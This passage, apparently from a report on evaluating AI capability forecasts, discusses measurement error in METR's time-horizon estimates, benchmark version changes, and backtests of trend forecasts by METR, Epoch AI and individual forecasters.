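All the error measures so far compare a forecast with an outcome that the analyst treats as known, but for AI capabilities that outcome is an estimate. METR infers a model's time horizon from its results on about 230 tasks, and a different set of tasks would have given a different figure. To show how much the figure could vary, METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random thousands of times, recalculates the time horizon each time, and publishes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

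The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 release of a larger task suite, version 1.1, and the last from Cotra.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 |

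If the measurement error for Opus 4.6 were normal on a log scale, its standard deviation would be about 0.9 doublings. A 60% interval would then span 1.6 doublings, slightly more than the 1.4 doublings of Cotra's 60% interval for the end of 2026. METR's estimate of the time horizon of a model it had already tested was therefore about as uncertain as Cotra's forecast of the record almost a year ahead.

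Measurement errors partly cancel when the starting value and the outturn come from the same tasks, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's estimate. Let u₀ be the measurement error at the forecast origin and u₁ the error in the outturn, both in doublings. A forecast that starts from the measured value then has

log error = τ × (ĝ − g) + u₀ − u₁

If both measurement errors have a standard deviation of one doubling, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings if the errors are independent, but only 0.6 if their correlation is 0.8. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's time horizon.

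METR's intervals don't account for errors in the human task times. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for these errors widens the intervals by 14%.

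Errors in human times can also bias the time horizons. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this cuts the time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7.6 hours, though METR stresses how uncertain that is. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed human attempts instead raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Unlike random noise, this kind of bias doesn't average out over many forecasts.

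### How noise changes the scores

Suppose a method's forecasts have a root-mean-square error of one doubling relative to the true time horizon, and the measurements of that horizon have the same error. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the observed root-mean-square error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 doublings.

Noise in the true values raises every method's expected squared error by the same amount. The best method should still win in a long enough test, but its advantage looks smaller. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, two methods with true root-mean-square errors of 0.5 and 1 would have observed errors of about 1.1 and 1.4. The better method's error would look 21% smaller than the other's instead of 50% smaller. In a short backtest, noise can easily reverse the order.

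Noise also makes good intervals look too narrow. If a forecaster's distribution is correct and has a standard deviation of one doubling, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time but the measured value only 76% of the time. An analyst who checked coverage would call this forecaster overconfident. The forecaster would also get better proper scores by exaggerating the spread. Raising the standard deviation from 1 doubling to 1.4 improves the expected CRPS from 0.82 to 0.80.

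The wider distribution is correct if the question was what figure METR would publish, because the forecaster then had to account for measurement error, but it is too wide if the question was how capable the model would really be.

### Corrections from weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because instruments are imperfect and one station may have to represent a large area. One of their remedies is to widen each forecast by the measurement error before scoring it. If the forecast has a standard deviation of σ on the log scale and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s, the analyst scores a distribution with variance σ² + s². For a forecast made of simulated futures, the analyst adds a random measurement error to each simulated value. The forecaster with the correct spread of one doubling then gets the best expected score again.

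This method also works when the error is lopsided. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above, so a normal distribution describes the error poorly. The analyst can instead calculate the difference between each of METR's resampled estimates and the published figure, then draw errors from those differences.

The other remedy is to correct the score so that, averaged over the measurement error, it equals the score against the true value. For squared log error, this means subtracting s². In the example, the observed average of 2 becomes 1, which is the right answer. For a normal forecast with mean μ and a measured value y, both in doublings, the corrected logarithmic score is

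ln σ + [(y − μ)² − s²] / (2σ²) + 0.92

The table gives expected scores when the true forecast error and the measurement error are both one doubling.

| Forecast standard deviation | Scored against the true value | Scored against the measurement | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling (correct) | 1.42 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| 1.4 doublings | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.52 |

Corrected scores only make sense as averages, because a single one can be negative. For example, a forecast half a doubling from the measured value has a corrected squared error of −0.75. Both remedies, widening the forecast's spread and subtracting s², require a good estimate of s. If the true measurement error is 14% larger than the analyst assumes, the corrected squared error in the example comes out at 1.3 instead of 1. Widening is usually easier because it works with any proper score. Subtracting s² is better for a bare trend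 line, which has no spread to widen.

### When the benchmark changes version

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed many of the old ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The time horizon therefore grew by 4.0 doublings between those two models on version 1.0 and by 5.9 on version 1.1.

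A forecaster who had predicted the version 1.0 growth exactly would have forecast 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is 0.6 doublings too low on version 1.1. If the same growth starts from the new figure for GPT-4, the forecast drops to 58 minutes, which is 1.9 doublings too low.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the link between the two versions across seven models by fitting

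log₂(new) = α + β × log₂(old)

If the slope β were 1, the new version would multiply every time horizon by the same factor, and forecasts of growth would carry over unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. At 1.206, each doubling on version 1.0 is about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, so a forecast of two doublings a year that was correct on version 1.0 would look 0.4 doublings too low on version 1.1 after one year. METR's own estimate of the doubling time for the trend since 2023 also fell on version 1.1, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

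An analyst could use the fitted line to convert old forecasts, but seven models are too few to estimate it precisely enough. Within Costa's interval, four doublings on the old version could correspond to anywhere from 4.1 to 5.6 on the new one. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

A backtest is safer if it uses one version of the data throughout. This is hard over long periods because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on version 1.1. Its trend since 2019 combines those models' old figures with the new ones.

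Costa also compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope was 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. Slopes can differ this much even when a new test is 1 logit harder for every model. Two models that scored 80% and 90% on the old test would score 60% and 77% on the new one. The gap between them would be the same in logits, but 1.7 times as large in percentage points and 2.2 times as large in logarithms.

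This suggests that logits are the natural scale for transferring a forecast from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, but the evidence is limited. With six models, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by roughly 25%, and a lower chance of detecting smaller differences. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test and doesn't assume that the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

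### When the estimation method changes

Even when the tasks stay the same, a time horizon depends on how the analyst turns successes and failures into one number. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer lengths. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, or 0.6 doublings.

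METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape from data on 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Their estimates predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 of the proper scores they used. For some models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, but for the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

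Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Backtests that use measured values from the GPT-4 era are especially sensitive to the estimation method, because a small change in success rate moves the time horizon a long way where the curve of success rate against task length is flat. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

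More attempts at the same tasks would do little to reduce the noise, because they mostly repeat the first result. When a model attempted a task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Better measurements therefore require more tasks.

The statistical model matters even more at higher success rates. In a re-analysis posted on LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argued that METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% time horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was about 15 minutes.

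METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. Moss conceded that METR's method does not assume average difficulty, but doubted that it matches the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty. At a 50% success rate, Moss's two definitions give the same answer, so this dispute does not affect forecasts of the 50% time horizon.

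Moss also fitted four shapes of growth in ability: a straight line (which implies exponential growth in time horizons), two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. On average, the time horizon reached one month in September 2028 under the straight line and in November 2027 under the faster accelerating curve. Under the curve that levels off, it almost never reached one month. Moss adds that the forecast ranges are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

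### What to fix before the outturn arrives

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by specifying in advance which number will count. They should name the benchmark version, success rate, estimation method and testing setup. On identical tasks, GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with METR's old testing software and 6.0 minutes with the new software. Forecasters should also state how cheating will be handled. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

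A backtest also needs a rule for which version of a revised value to score against. According to Metavert, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The correction would change a forecast of 13 hours from too low to too high.

A backtest can score a forecast against the first published figure or the latest one. Economists face the same choice with GDP, which statistical agencies revise for years. The first figure is available early and never changes, but it may contain mistakes. The latest figure is usually more accurate, but a score based on it is never final. A sensible compromise is to use the figure that stands on a set date, such as six months after the date forecast, for a benchmark version named in advance. The score then reflects corrections made by that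 date, but not changes to the benchmark's tasks.

The forecast also needs a rule for when no usable figure appears. METR has not published time horizons for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It also calls version 1.1 unreliable above 16 hours, and nearly all of Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is above that limit. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, but thought METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure it. If the only firm result is that the record exceeds 16 hours, an analyst can score the probability that the forecast gave to that outcome. A lognormal distribution fitted to Cotra's January numbers gives a probability of about 76%, for a logarithmic score of about 0.3.

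## What have backtests of AI trends found, and does the choice of measure matter?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses a backtest to examine whether AI progress has sped up. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts the results of later models. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, the natural logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

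| Curve | Growth that it allows |
|---|---|
| Global linear | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line, with one change of slope if the data support it |
| Log-augmented linear | A rate that rises slowly |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
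| Exponential | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite on a finite date |

Because the time horizons are in logarithms, the straight line stands for ordinary exponential growth.

Epoch AI started the test with four or five observations, the fewest it thought each curve needed. It fitted every curve to them, scored the predictions for later models, added one observation and repeated the process. The first origin was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated root-mean-square errors for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as the main score in advance so that it could not pick the lead time with the neatest result.

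Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures, and the reasoning split did best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's tight limits of five attempts and no outside tools may differ from what developers have been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

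METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola. The two results are compatible. METR explains that it compared how closely the curves fitted existing data from 2019 to March 2025, when few reasoning models existed. Epoch AI scored predictions of later models and had another year of data.

### What Epoch AI's scoring rewards

Scoring the time horizons in minutes would have favored the straight line over curves that overshoot, and taking logarithms removes that advantage. The three indices already behave roughly like logarithms. Epoch AI also ranks the curves separately on each measure, so it doesn't have to decide how many index points equal one doubling.

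Squaring the errors favours curves that avoid large misses. Most of the accelerating curves have three or four parameters, and at the first origin they have only four or five points to fit. A single wild early forecast could raise a curve's average error enough to rank it below other curves, even if its later forecasts were accurate. Such a curve may have ranked lower because it is hard to estimate from so few points, not because its shape is wrong. Taking the median error over all origins would show which explanation is right.

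Epoch AI calculated errors both per release and per day, because developers release models at uneven intervals. If a curve is wrong by 0.2 doublings for four months, in which one model comes out, and by 1 doubling for the next two months, in which four come out, its root-mean-square error is 0.90 doublings when averaged over releases and 0.60 when averaged over days. The per-release score suits predicting how good the next model will be, while the per-day score suits estimating the state of the art on a given date. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under both measures.

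To test how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. For a series with fewer than 20 observations, beating the winner in one trial was enough. Several accelerating curves met this standard on each individual measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

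The result largely depends on one event, the arrival of reasoning models, and leaving out single observations can't test for that dependence. All four series cover this event, so the backtest contains only one acceleration. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the first forecast origins for time horizons and the capabilities index. At those origins, nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models or known that the distinction would matter. The backtest is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that forecasters who split their data by type of model will predict the next change.

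The curves also give single numbers without a range, so the backtest leaves their uncertainty untested.

### Scoring METR's trend of 2025

METR's original trend, published in March 2025, can now be scored over a full year. It showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. One of the best models at the time was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon.

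The forecast's starting value depends on the version of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 56 minutes on the old tasks and 60 minutes on the new ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 an actual time horizon of 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes). METR used the new tasks for Opus 4.6, so a forecast starting from 60 minutes has starting and actual values from the same tasks.

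A forecaster in early 2025 could also have used a faster rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days using only 2024 models. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. Those two fits include models released after February 2025, so they show how a forecaster with hindsight would have done. The CRPS values in the table were calculated by treating every forecast as a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling.

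| Doubling time | Forecast | Error in minutes | Percentage error | Log error in doublings | Date error | CRPS in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 197 minutes | −522 | 73% | −1.87 | 13.1 months late | 1.33 |
| 143 days | 352 minutes | −367 | 51% | −1.03 | 4.8 months late | 0.62 |
| 109 days (hindsight) | 613 minutes | −106 | 15% | −0.23 | 0.8 months late | 0.25 |
| 89 days (hindsight) | 1,043 minutes | +324 | 45% | +0.54 | 1.6 months early | 0.35 |

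The four forecasts rank in the same order on every measure, but the gaps between them differ. The seven-month trend's error is 1.4 times the 143-day trend's by percentage error, 1.8 times by log error, and 2.7 times by date. If the seven-month forecast starts from 50 minutes, METR's first rounded figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it comes to 164 minutes, which is 2.1 doublings (77%) too low and about 15 months late.

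The seven-month trend looks fairly accurate compared with a forecast of no change, with a relative error of 0.52, but that forecast misses by 3.6 doublings. The seven-month trend is the natural benchmark because it assumes that past growth continues. The 143-day trend has a relative error of 0.55 against it, so giving more weight to recent models nearly halved the error.

The published uncertainty was far too narrow to use for forecasting. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time in the past trend. Starting from 60 minutes, those doubling times give 275 and 172 minutes after a year, and the actual result was 2.6 times the higher figure. Someone who used the confidence interval as a prediction interval would have had a logarithmic score above 50. Widening the standard deviation to one doubling would have cut that score to about 2.6, while CRPS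 would only have fallen from 1.7 to 1.3.

Forecast error can also build up unevenly over a year. The next table compares the two forecasts that were possible at the time with METR's measurements of four models on the new tasks.

| Model | Months after the origin | Time horizon | Log error of the 7-month trend | Log error of the 143-day trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 121 minutes | −0.73 | −0.59 |
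| GPT-5 | 6 | 214 minutes | −0.98 | −0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 320 minutes | −1.13 | −0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 719 minutes | −1.87 | −1.03 |

The 143-day trend fell behind almost immediately, when o3 came out, and then kept pace for seven months. Its error then doubled with the release of Opus 4.6. The first three figures predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting, which lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings. The last jump is therefore probably a little larger than these figures show.

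Epoch AI's main score has a six-month limit, so it would have included only o3 and GPT-5. On those two models, the seven-month trend would have had a root-mean-square error of 0.86 doublings (0.60 in natural logs), and the 143-day trend 0.57 doublings. The two trends rank the same as over the full year, but the six-month limit leaves out the largest error in the series.

### Changing the outturn

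Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported that METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, before the correction, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate was 7 hours 11 minutes. Dropping the public tasks changes the result by 5% to 10% for most models, but it made a larger difference for Opus 4.6 because the model did very well on a few public optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

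| Figure used for Opus 4.6 | 7 months | 143 days | 109 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 14.5 hours | −2.1 | −1.3 | −0.5 | **+0.3** |
| Corrected estimate, 12.0 hours | −1.9 | −1.0 | **−0.2** | +0.5 |
| Private tasks only, 7.2 hours | −1.1 | **−0.3** | +0.5 | +1.3 |

The numbers are log errors in doublings, and the smallest in each row is in bold. A different trend has the smallest error under each of METR's three figures for the actual result, and all three figures are defensible. The seven-month trend is too low in every row, so that finding is more reliable than any ranking of the faster trends.

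Growth rates are less sensitive to measurement error than single values. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human task times in several ways, and the estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change in a seven-month doubling time alters a one-year forecast by less than 0.2 doublings. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, which could bias the estimate.

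### Individual forecasts of time horizons

The METR trend was too low for 2025, but some people had expected much faster progress. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, which set the record that month, reached 138 minutes on the old tasks, 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. On the new tasks, it was 1.2 doublings short. Opus 4.6 reached 8 hours about six months later.

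By August, ryan_greenblatt estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year. Continuing that pace from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks gives 546 minutes for February 2026, which is 0.4 doublings too low. The long-run trend of doubling every seven months gives 388 minutes from the same starting point, which is 0.9 doublings too low. Starting the forecast six months later halves the long-run trend's error, but the recent rate is still more accurate.

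An analyst can provisionally score Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 against the 40 hours (a working week) that Faisal reported for November. Her median of 24 hours would be 0.7 doublings, or 40%, too low. The 40 hours would be at the top of her 60% interval, and her weighted interval score would be 0.43 doublings. Cotra writes that continuing the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so raising the forecast to 24 made it more accurate.

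In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that models would have a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. If the record stays near 40 hours, even 100 would be 1.3 doublings, or 150%, too high. The revision would then have made her forecast worse on both measures, though percentage error overstates how much worse because the first forecast was too low and the second too high. Neither forecast's error is final, because the record can still rise in December.

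### Surveys and tournaments

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 respondents, after filtering, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

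The revenue forecast was too low and the public concern forecast was too high, so percentage error would understate the revenue miss relative to the public concern miss.

The respondents also didn't share a forecast origin. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through, so Binksmith and colleagues could compare forecasts made before and after the announcement. An analyst ranking individual respondents would also have to separate those groups, or late respondents would get credit for information that early ones lacked.

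The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covers a longer lead time. It collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the experts and superforecasters performed equally well overall.

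That tie alone is weak evidence about AI forecasts, because the average covers questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and a group could have done better on one subject and worse on another. The tie also can't show whether forecasters who are accurate over three years are also accurate over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to examine that link once questions about 2030 resolve.

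Some forecasters don't state probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions each year and publicly grades them the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partly right predictions count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

Publishing the misses makes this record much more useful than most yearly predictions, but a hit rate depends on how hard the predictions were as well as on the forecasters' skill. Someone who predicted only near-certainties could score 100%. The predictions carried no probabilities, so a 48% hit rate might have been excellent, if the forecasters thought each one was an even bet, or a sign of serious overconfidence, if they were 90% sure. A list of predicted events also leaves out important developments that nobody thought to predict,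 so it will miss many cases where progress was faster than expected.

For training compute, the backtest of model counts described earlier reported only coverage, so nobody can rank it against the forecasts here.

### Forecasts judged against work inside AI companies

The METR trend appears too low when compared with METR's own measurements of the outcome. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that it is too high, using data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times those figures, respectively.

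In logs, these gaps run from 5.0 to 6.8 doublings, several times as large as any error in the METR case. As percentages, they run from 3,200% to 11,300%. The choice of measure hardly matters here, because both make the extrapolations look very poor and rank them the same way.

But calling the gap a forecast error assumes that both figures measure the same thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while work inside a company is messier. A time horizon also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A time horizon based on contractors would be longer than one based on maintainers by a similar factor, which could explain a large part of a 33-fold gap.

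Naam's argument from growth rates is stronger. OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the METR extrapolation implied. A constant difference between contractors and maintainers can't explain the slower growth, because it would cancel out of a growth rate. But four months is a short period, and a forecast of growth on METR's tasks could be right even if company work improves more slowly.

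### When the measure reverses a ranking

In most of these cases, the forecasts being compared all missed in the same direction. The seven-month and 143-day trends were both too low, and the extrapolations that Naam criticises were all too high. When two point forecasts are on the same side of the actual value, the closer one has the smaller error whether the error is measured in minutes, percentages or logs.

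These error measures can rank two forecasts differently on a single outcome only if one forecast is too low and the other too high. If the forecasts are a and b, their absolute errors are equal when the outcome is the arithmetic mean, (a + b)/2. Their percentage errors are equal at the same point, because both have the same denominator. Their log errors are equal at the geometric mean, √(ab), which is lower. Log error therefore disagrees with the other two measures only if the outcome falls between the two means.

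The 143-day trend gives a forecast of 352 minutes for Opus 4.6, and the 89-day trend gives 1,043 minutes. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is 606 minutes and the arithmetic mean is 698. Log error and percentage error favor different forecasts only when the measured value falls between these means. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, so both measures favor the 89-day trend. Had METR measured 650 minutes, the 89-day trend would have won by log error and the 143-day trend by percentage error. The range of disagreement widens as the forecasts move apart. Its upper end is 6% above its lower end if the forecasts differ by a factor of two, and 74% above it if they differ by a factor of ten.

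The same log error amounts to fewer months on a faster trend, so date errors and value errors can rank the forecasts differently. These two forecasts would have equal date errors if the result were 533 minutes. If the result fell between 533 and 606 minutes, the 89-day trend would have the smaller date error, but the 143-day trend would have the smaller value error.

Rankings based on average error over several outcomes reverse more easily when the measure changes, because each measure gives different weight to periods of slow and fast growth. This is why percentage error could favour the slow forecaster in the earlier two-year example while log error gave a tie. Epoch AI's comparison could have the same problem, because its straight line tends to undershoot and its steepest curves can overshoot. Its ranking was calculated on a log scale and might change if the errors were measured in minutes.

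Measures also tend to agree when one method is consistently better. METR compared several ways of turning task results into time horizons and scored each on families of tasks left out of the fit. It reports that the version that gave every model the same slope did best on both squared error and the logarithmic score. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates likewise beat the alternative on all 12 scores they tried.

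The ranking of the two METR trends depends more on measurement noise than on the choice between log and percentage error. If the error in the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings, as its interval suggests, there is roughly a 9% chance that the true value is between 606 and 698 minutes, where the two measures disagree. There is about a 39% chance that it is below 606 minutes, where the 143-day trend is the better forecast by both measures.
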